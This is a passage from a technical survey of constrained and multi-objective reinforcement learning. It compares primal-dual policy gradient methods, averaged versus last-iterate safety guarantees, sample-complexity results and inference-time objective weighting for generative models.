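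Two details weaken the comparison. The horizontal axis shows macro steps, and in each one ARNPG-OMDA runs two inner loops of up to ten updates, while the baseline makes only one update. The tuned settings, α = 1 and η′ = 2, are also far from the theorem's conditions, which require α to be at least 750 and η′ to be at most 1/6. When the algorithms had to estimate values from samples, the plot showed total iterations instead. ARNPG-OMDA was still ahead for the first 200 iterations, and all methods came close to the optimum after 250.

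Acrobot is a harder test for the constrained algorithm. A simulated arm with two links and a motor at the joint between them must swing its tip up to a given height. Two costs count swings in prohibited directions, and each must stay below 50. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Averaged over ten random seeds, ARNPG-EPD earned more reward than NPG-PD and CRPO, and all three met both limits after a few early iterations. The results are for the current policy at each iteration, not an average over training.

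Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of inner steps between 1, 2, 5 and 10. One step gave the least stable run but met the limits soonest. Five or ten steps gave smoother runs that took longer to meet them, because the algorithm makes more updates with a combined reward that is already out of date. Two steps worked best, which is far fewer than the theory requires, though the theory is meant to guarantee a certain accuracy rather than the best result after 300 iterations.

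The one-step version also helps separate the effects of the anchor and the multipliers. When the inner loop starts, the policy is identical to the anchor, so the KL penalty and its gradient are zero. With a single inner step, ARNPG therefore takes a plain NPG step and the anchor has no effect. The small constrained experiment used this setting, so its good results come from the modified multipliers. On Acrobot, the one-step version ended with a mean reward of 181.8, the lowest of the four versions but still above both baselines. This suggests that the multipliers account for at least part of the advantage there too.

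The last constrained test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with continuous states and actions and a speed limit of 82.748. The strongest earlier method for this task was FOCOPS, which builds on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. For a fair comparison, Zhou and colleagues replaced the NPG steps with PPO. Over five seeds, their versions with one, two and five inner steps earned more reward than FOCOPS, NPG-PD and CRPO at similar speeds.

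The paper's theorems do not cover the Acrobot or Hopper tests. The proofs assume exact gradients and a separate parameter for every state-action pair, but the tests use sampled data and neural networks, and the Hopper test does not use NPG. The tests, run with few seeds, are evidence that the ideas are useful as heuristics on two simulated robots.

### Learning from samples

Sampling adds a difficulty that ordinary reinforcement learning does not have. The direction of improvement depends on the objectives' current values, and a non-linear function of a noisy estimate is usually biased. Suppose an objective's true value is 0.5, so its proportional-fairness weight should be 2. If the estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, it is right on average, but the average weight is (2.5 + 1.67)/2 = 2.08.

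Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trace the slow rates of earlier policy gradient methods to this bias. If the gradient of F is only Lipschitz, meaning it changes at a bounded rate, they can bound the bias by a multiple of 1/√B for a batch of B trajectories. An error of ε then requires about 1/ε² trajectories per iteration, and the earlier analysis gave a total of Õ(1/ε⁴) samples.

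Their remedy is a multi-level Monte Carlo estimate. The algorithm first computes the weights from a single trajectory. It then draws a random level q with probability 2^−q, collects 2^q trajectories, and computes the weights once from all of them and once from the first half. It multiplies the difference by 2^q and adds the result to the single-trajectory estimate. On average, this sum equals the estimate from the largest batch allowed, but the expected number of trajectories grows only with the logarithm of that batch size. This reduces the total to Õ(1/ε²), the best possible order for ordinary reinforcement learning.

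If the second derivatives of F also change at a bounded rate, the bias shrinks like 1/B, so plain NPG achieves the same order. In the example above, using four times as many trajectories halves the typical error. The estimates become 0.45 and 0.55, and the average weight is 2.02, so the bias falls by a factor of four.

These results rest on different assumptions from the ARNPG theorems, so they do not simply extend those theorems to sampled data. Ganesh and Aggarwal assume that the Fisher information matrix stays safely invertible, which rules out tabular softmax policies for the reason given in the previous section. They allow general parameterised policies, but an error remains if the policy class cannot represent good enough behaviour. For proportional fairness, every value must also stay above some positive level.

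They describe their guarantees as the first of optimal order for policy gradient methods on these problems. But Guidobene, Benedetti and Arapovic (2025), in *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a bound of Õ(M⁵/ε²) for M objectives, under different assumptions. Their algorithm, MO-TSIVR-PG, occasionally estimates the values and the gradient from a large batch. In between, it uses small batches to estimate only how much they have changed since the last policy, which is less noisy when the policy has changed little.

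Doubling the number of objectives, M, multiplies the bound by 32. The proof also needs an overparameterised policy class, in which nearby value vectors correspond to nearby parameters and the policy can always move its values straight towards the optimum. Without this assumption or concavity, Guidobene and colleagues prove only that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is small, with Õ(M³/ε³) samples. They criticise the ARNPG guarantees for relying on a parameterisation that grows with the number of states and actions. This describes the theorems fairly, although Zhou and colleagues ran the algorithms with neural networks.

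*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, November 2026) also deals with exploration. It maximises concave functions of the visitation distribution in large problems with known low-dimensional features. The algorithm uses optimistic estimates for rarely visited parts of the problem, so it doesn't need a simulator that can start from any state. It uses Õ(1/ε⁴) trajectories when it collects fresh data for each policy, and Õ(1/ε²) when it reuses old data, up to an error that depends on the policy class.

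Lin and colleagues require the objective to split into a separate term for each time step. The logarithm of a total value does not split this way, so their theorems do not cover proportional fairness between long-run rewards. Their setting is therefore not more general than ARNPG's, even though every concave function of the values is also a concave function of the visitation distribution.

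## What do the guarantees mean for reward and safety in practice?

PMD-PD and ARNPG-EPD each produce a series of policies and a multiplier. Once training has settled, the multiplier indicates how strongly the constraint limits reward.

### The multiplier as a price

At the optimum, the Lagrange multiplier is the reward lost per unit of extra safety. In the two-action example, the best policy takes the risky action with probability 1 − b/0.8. Raising the threshold b from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers both this probability and the reward from 0.25 to 0.2375. The lost reward, 0.0125, equals the optimal multiplier, 1.25, times the increase in b, 0.01.

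In this example, the reward given up per unit increase in the threshold b is the same for all b up to 0.8. In larger problems, the best achievable reward is a concave, piecewise linear function of b, so this rate can jump as b rises, and the multiplier λ only measures the reward lost through small changes in b. λ can also be misleading if read too early, as in the worked run of PMD-PD, where it was 1.95 after eight macro steps, far above the true rate.

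A designer cannot fix the multiplier λ instead of choosing a threshold, because at λ = 1.25 every policy in the example maximises the combined reward, including the unsafe ones. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues call treating a CMDP as an ordinary MDP with a fixed multiplier the "scalarization fallacy". The designer therefore has to choose the threshold, just as they have to choose between a constraint, fairness and max-min. The algorithms add no safety beyond this, because whenever the multiplier is positive, the optimal policy meets the threshold exactly.

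### What a constraint in expectation allows

The optimal policy in the example takes the risky action a quarter of the time. Over 1,000 uses, about 250 end with a safety score of 0 and the rest with 0.8. A policy that scored 0.6 every time would satisfy the constraint equally well. If the designer needs a score of at least 0.6 on every use, the policy must always take the safe action and earn no reward.

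Discounting weakens the constraint further in long runs. With γ = 0.9, a loss of safety at step 50 counts only about 0.5% as much as the same loss at the start.

The designer can partly control this through the choice of safety signal. In a one-step problem, if the signal is 1 for a safe outcome and 0 for an unsafe one, the constrained value is the probability of a safe outcome, so the threshold directly limits the failure rate.

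### What averaging hides

PMD-PD's theorem takes a second average, over all the policies in the run, before comparing the constrained value with the threshold. If one policy falls 0.3 short of the threshold and another exceeds it by 0.3, the two cancel out and count as no violation.

In the worked run, η′ = 1, so each macro step adds the current shortfall to λ, which starts at 0. After 22 steps the shortfalls therefore sum to the final λ, 1.20, and the average violation is 1.20/22, or about 0.055. This average hides the fact that 11 of the 22 policies break the constraint, by as much as 0.43. As long as λ stays bounded, the average violation keeps shrinking like 1/K, however widely the individual policies swing.

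The plots for the 20-state test use the same kind of average, so the slopes near −1 don't show how safe any one policy was. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the constrained test with sampled data, they also plotted the current policy, which met the constraint after a few iterations for all three algorithms.

A mixture policy, which draws one of the K policies at random and follows it throughout, achieves the averaged values in practice. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state can give a different result. In the earlier two-move problem, drawing at random between a policy that always moves correctly and one that never does earns 0.5 on average, but averaging their action probabilities earns only 0.25.

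The last line of PMD-PD returns (1/K) Σ π_k. Read literally, this is an average of action probabilities, and its theorem does not cover that policy in general. ARNPG-EPD instead returns a policy chosen at random from those produced during the run, which matches its theorem.

One can also average the policies' visitation distributions and convert the result into a single policy by dividing each d(s,a) by the total for its state. This policy's values are exactly the averages of the original policies' values. But computing visitation distributions requires the transition probabilities or good estimates of them, which are hard to get in large problems.

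Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that a mixture policy requires storing every policy from the run, and that its safety guarantee holds only on average over the random draw. If one draw is enough, the storage problem is easy to fix, since the designer can draw the iteration number before training and save only that iteration's policy. The safety objection is more serious, because in the worked run a single draw has an even chance of selecting a policy that breaks the constraint.

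If the designer can measure values accurately, it makes more sense to keep the best policy that meets the constraint. In the worked run, that is the policy after 18 macro steps, which earns 0.231 against an optimum of 0.25. The theorem does not guarantee that every run contains such a policy.

### Adding a margin

Liu and colleagues also give a version with no average violation, PMD-PD-Zero. It runs the same algorithm on a slightly stricter problem:

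maximise R(π) subject to G(π) ≥ b + c/K

PMD-PD can meet the original constraint threshold on average if it runs with a constraint that is stricter by c/K, where K is the planned number of macro steps and c is a constant. Its average violation of the stricter constraint is at most a constant divided by K, so a large enough c offsets the violation. Computing c requires the Slater margin ξ, which PMD-PD does not need without the tightening. The run must also last at least 2c/ξ macro steps so that the tightening uses no more than half of ξ.

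The multiplier shows what the margin costs. In the two-action example, a margin of 0.05 raises the threshold to 0.65 and lowers the best reward by 1.25 × 0.05 = 0.0625. In general, the theorem adds this term to PMD-PD's bound on the optimality gap:

2c / (Kξ(1 − γ))

Mixing the optimal policy with just enough of a strictly safe one to meet the stricter constraint gives the same term. This term shrinks like 1/K, so the rate for reward does not change. But the guarantee of zero violation still covers only the average over the run, so individual policies can be unsafe.

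### Staying safe while learning

The idea for PMD-PD-Zero's deliberate margin comes from an earlier paper by the same five people, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). It concerns a program that learns by acting in an unknown environment, so unsafe behaviour during training does real harm. Training consists of K episodes of H steps each. The regret is the total reward lost over those episodes compared with using the optimal policy from the start. Earlier algorithms for unknown transition probabilities kept both the regret and the total constraint violation to order √K.

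The paper's first algorithm, OptPess-LP, starts with a policy that the designer knows to be strictly safe, with margin ξ. Before each episode, it estimates the environment from past data. Where data are scarce, it assumes high rewards, which encourages exploration, but low safety. It then solves a linear programme to find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are safe under this cautious estimate. At first there may be no such policy, so the algorithm repeats the known safe policy until the cautious estimate of that policy's margin is above ξ/2.

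With high probability, every policy that OptPess-LP runs meets the constraint, so there are no violations to cancel. For S states and A actions, the regret over a long run is

Õ( (H³/ξ) · √(S³AK) )

The opening phase can be long. The bound on its length grows like H⁴S³A/ξ² when the margin ξ is at most 1. With 20 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 1, that is 800 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is a worst-case bound, so the real number may be far smaller, but the bound gives little reassurance to someone who has only one robot to train.

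The other algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires only the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint, not the policy itself. It tightens the constraint by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√k in episode k, and it adjusts a multiplier instead of solving a linear programme. Its regret is of the same order, and its total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. However, episodes that satisfy the constraint with room to spare can offset violations in that total, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the constraint in early episodes.

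Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo later proposed Safe-PSRL in *A Safe Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*. This algorithm also doesn't need a known safe policy. It learns by posterior sampling, which means it randomly draws a plausible model of the environment and chooses actions based on that model.

All of these guarantees concern expected values. Even OptPess-LP can have a bad episode while following a policy that meets the constraint.

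### The final policy

Practitioners normally deploy the last policy that training produces, called the last iterate, but the theorems for PMD-PD and ARNPG-EPD don't cover it. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues wrote that a guarantee for the last iterate would be preferable, attributed the gap to the primal-dual method they had adapted from convex optimisation, and called the question an open research topic.

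The last iterate of PMD-PD may still be good, as its shrinking swings in the two-action example suggest.

In 2023, Ding and colleagues cited PMD-PD among the methods whose averages can hide oscillation. Their algorithm, RPG-PD, adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier, both weighted by τ. The modified problem has a single solution, and the policy and multiplier approach it together at a rate of ητ per iteration, where η is the step size. Getting within ε of the true optimum requires τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴, so it takes about 1/(ητ), or 1/ε⁶, iterations.

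Their other algorithm, OPG-PD, uses a two-stage update like ARNPG-OMDA's and converges at a linear rate. For this result, they assume that the optimal visitation distribution is unique and that training can start in any state. The rate depends on a problem-specific constant that can make convergence very slow. In their experiment, NPG-PD kept oscillating and its last policy violated the constraint, while RPG-PD's oscillation died down and OPG-PD had almost none.

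In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) extend their earlier work, begun in 2024, to deterministic policies. Their algorithm, C-PG, handles several constraints and continuous actions, and penalises only the multipliers. With a penalty of (ω/2)λ², the best multiplier for a given policy is its shortfall divided by ω, or zero if there is no shortfall. The two-action example needs a multiplier of 1.25, so the penalised solution breaks the constraint by 1.25ω, which is small when ω is small.

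C-PG's guarantee for the last iterate relies on gradient domination, which means that a policy whose value is far from the best must have a large gradient. Without it, training could stall at a poor policy. To get a deterministic policy, C-PG trains with random noise in the actions or the policy parameters and switches the noise off at the end. Under further conditions, the result converges to the best deterministic policy. In a CMDP, that policy can be much worse than the best random one. In the two-action example, it earns 0 instead of 0.25. The loss may be smaller with continuous actions, since a robot can push at half force instead of pushing at full force half the time.

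In 2026, Lu and colleagues tested NPG-PD and their own method on a two-armed problem much like the two-action example. One arm gives a reward of 1 and the other a safety score of 1, and expected safety must be at least 0.7. The best policy picks the rewarding arm 30% of the time. NPG-PD oscillated around this policy, while their method settled close to it.

Their method also adds an entropy bonus, which leaves only one best policy at the optimal multiplier. In the two-action example with a bonus of weight 0.1, the best policy at the multiplier 1.39 takes the risky action with probability 0.25. So once the algorithm has found a good multiplier, it can compute a single policy from it.

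The two-loop version nearly solves the policy problem for each multiplier before adjusting the multiplier, and needs Õ(1/ε²) policy updates in total. The primal-dual version makes one policy update per multiplier update. One is enough because the multiplier changes slowly, so the best policy for the new multiplier is close to the current policy. This version needs Õ(1/ε^3.5) policy updates if it starts from a policy that is nearly optimal for the first multiplier. The exponent falls to 2.75 with two policy updates per multiplier update, and to about 2.4 with three.

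The table compares the results for small problems with exact gradients. The figures for ε = 0.01 leave out constants and, except for OPG-PD, logarithms, so they show only how the rates scale.

| Method | Guarantee covers | Policy updates for error ε | At ε = 0.01 | Assumptions beyond Slater's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMD-PD, ARNPG-EPD | Average over the run | Õ(1/ε) | 100 | None |
| Two-loop method of Lu and colleagues | Last iterate | Õ(1/ε²) | 10,000 | None |
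| Primal-dual method of Lu and colleagues | Last iterate | Õ(1/ε^3.5) | 10 million | None |
| RPG-PD | Last iterate | Õ(1/ε⁶) | 1 trillion | Disputed |
| OPG-PD | Last iterate | log²(1/ε) | 21 | Start covers all states; unique optimal visitation distribution |

Lu and colleagues list RPG-PD as needing coverage, the assumption that training can start in every state, but Ding and colleagues say the method doesn't need it. The constants in the main convergence theorem support Ding and colleagues, since none of them depends on how often a policy visits a state. However, Ding and colleagues don't specify the constant in the final 1/ε⁶ result.

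The coverage assumption can conflict with safety because, as Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2021, a safe system should avoid dangerous states even at the start of training. Several faster methods for the last iterate rely on this assumption, including OPG-PD, the bisection method of Ying and colleagues and the cutting-plane method from 2022. The main advance by Lu and colleagues is handling several constraints without it.

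Their experiments don't test that advantage, because both of their larger test problems are equally likely to start in any state. On these problems, which have 21 and 25 states, the primal-dual version approached the optimum faster than five other last-iterate methods and did not oscillate. The comparison did not include PMD-PD or ARNPG.

### Changing the trade-off after training

With all of these algorithms, the designer sets the thresholds or the criterion before training, so changing the trade-off normally requires retraining. Two papers that Kalathil co-wrote in 2025 present methods that let users of a generative model set the weights of several objectives when they use it.

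*Diffusion Blend* (2025) deals with diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Kalathil and co-authors fine-tune one model for each reward, such as visual appeal or how well the image fits the prompt. At each step, they blend the models' outputs according to how the user weights the rewards. A second version lets the user control how far the images may depart from those of the original model. In their tests, the blends did better than earlier methods and came close to or surpassed models fine-tuned separately for each preference.

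*MAVIS* (2025) does something similar for language models, with objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Kalathil and co-authors train a small value model for each objective to estimate how well a partly written answer will turn out. They combine these estimates using the user's weights, then use the result to adjust the language model's probabilities for the next piece of text without changing the model itself. MAVIS did better than methods that fine-tune a model for each objective and then combine the models, and came close to a model fine-tuned for the user's exact preferences.

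Fixed weights work better here than in the two-action machine because both methods also penalise departures from the original model. As with an entropy bonus, behaviour then changes gradually with the weights instead of jumping from one extreme to the other. But a weight doesn't set a minimum, so a user who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.6 still doesn't know how harmless the answers will be.
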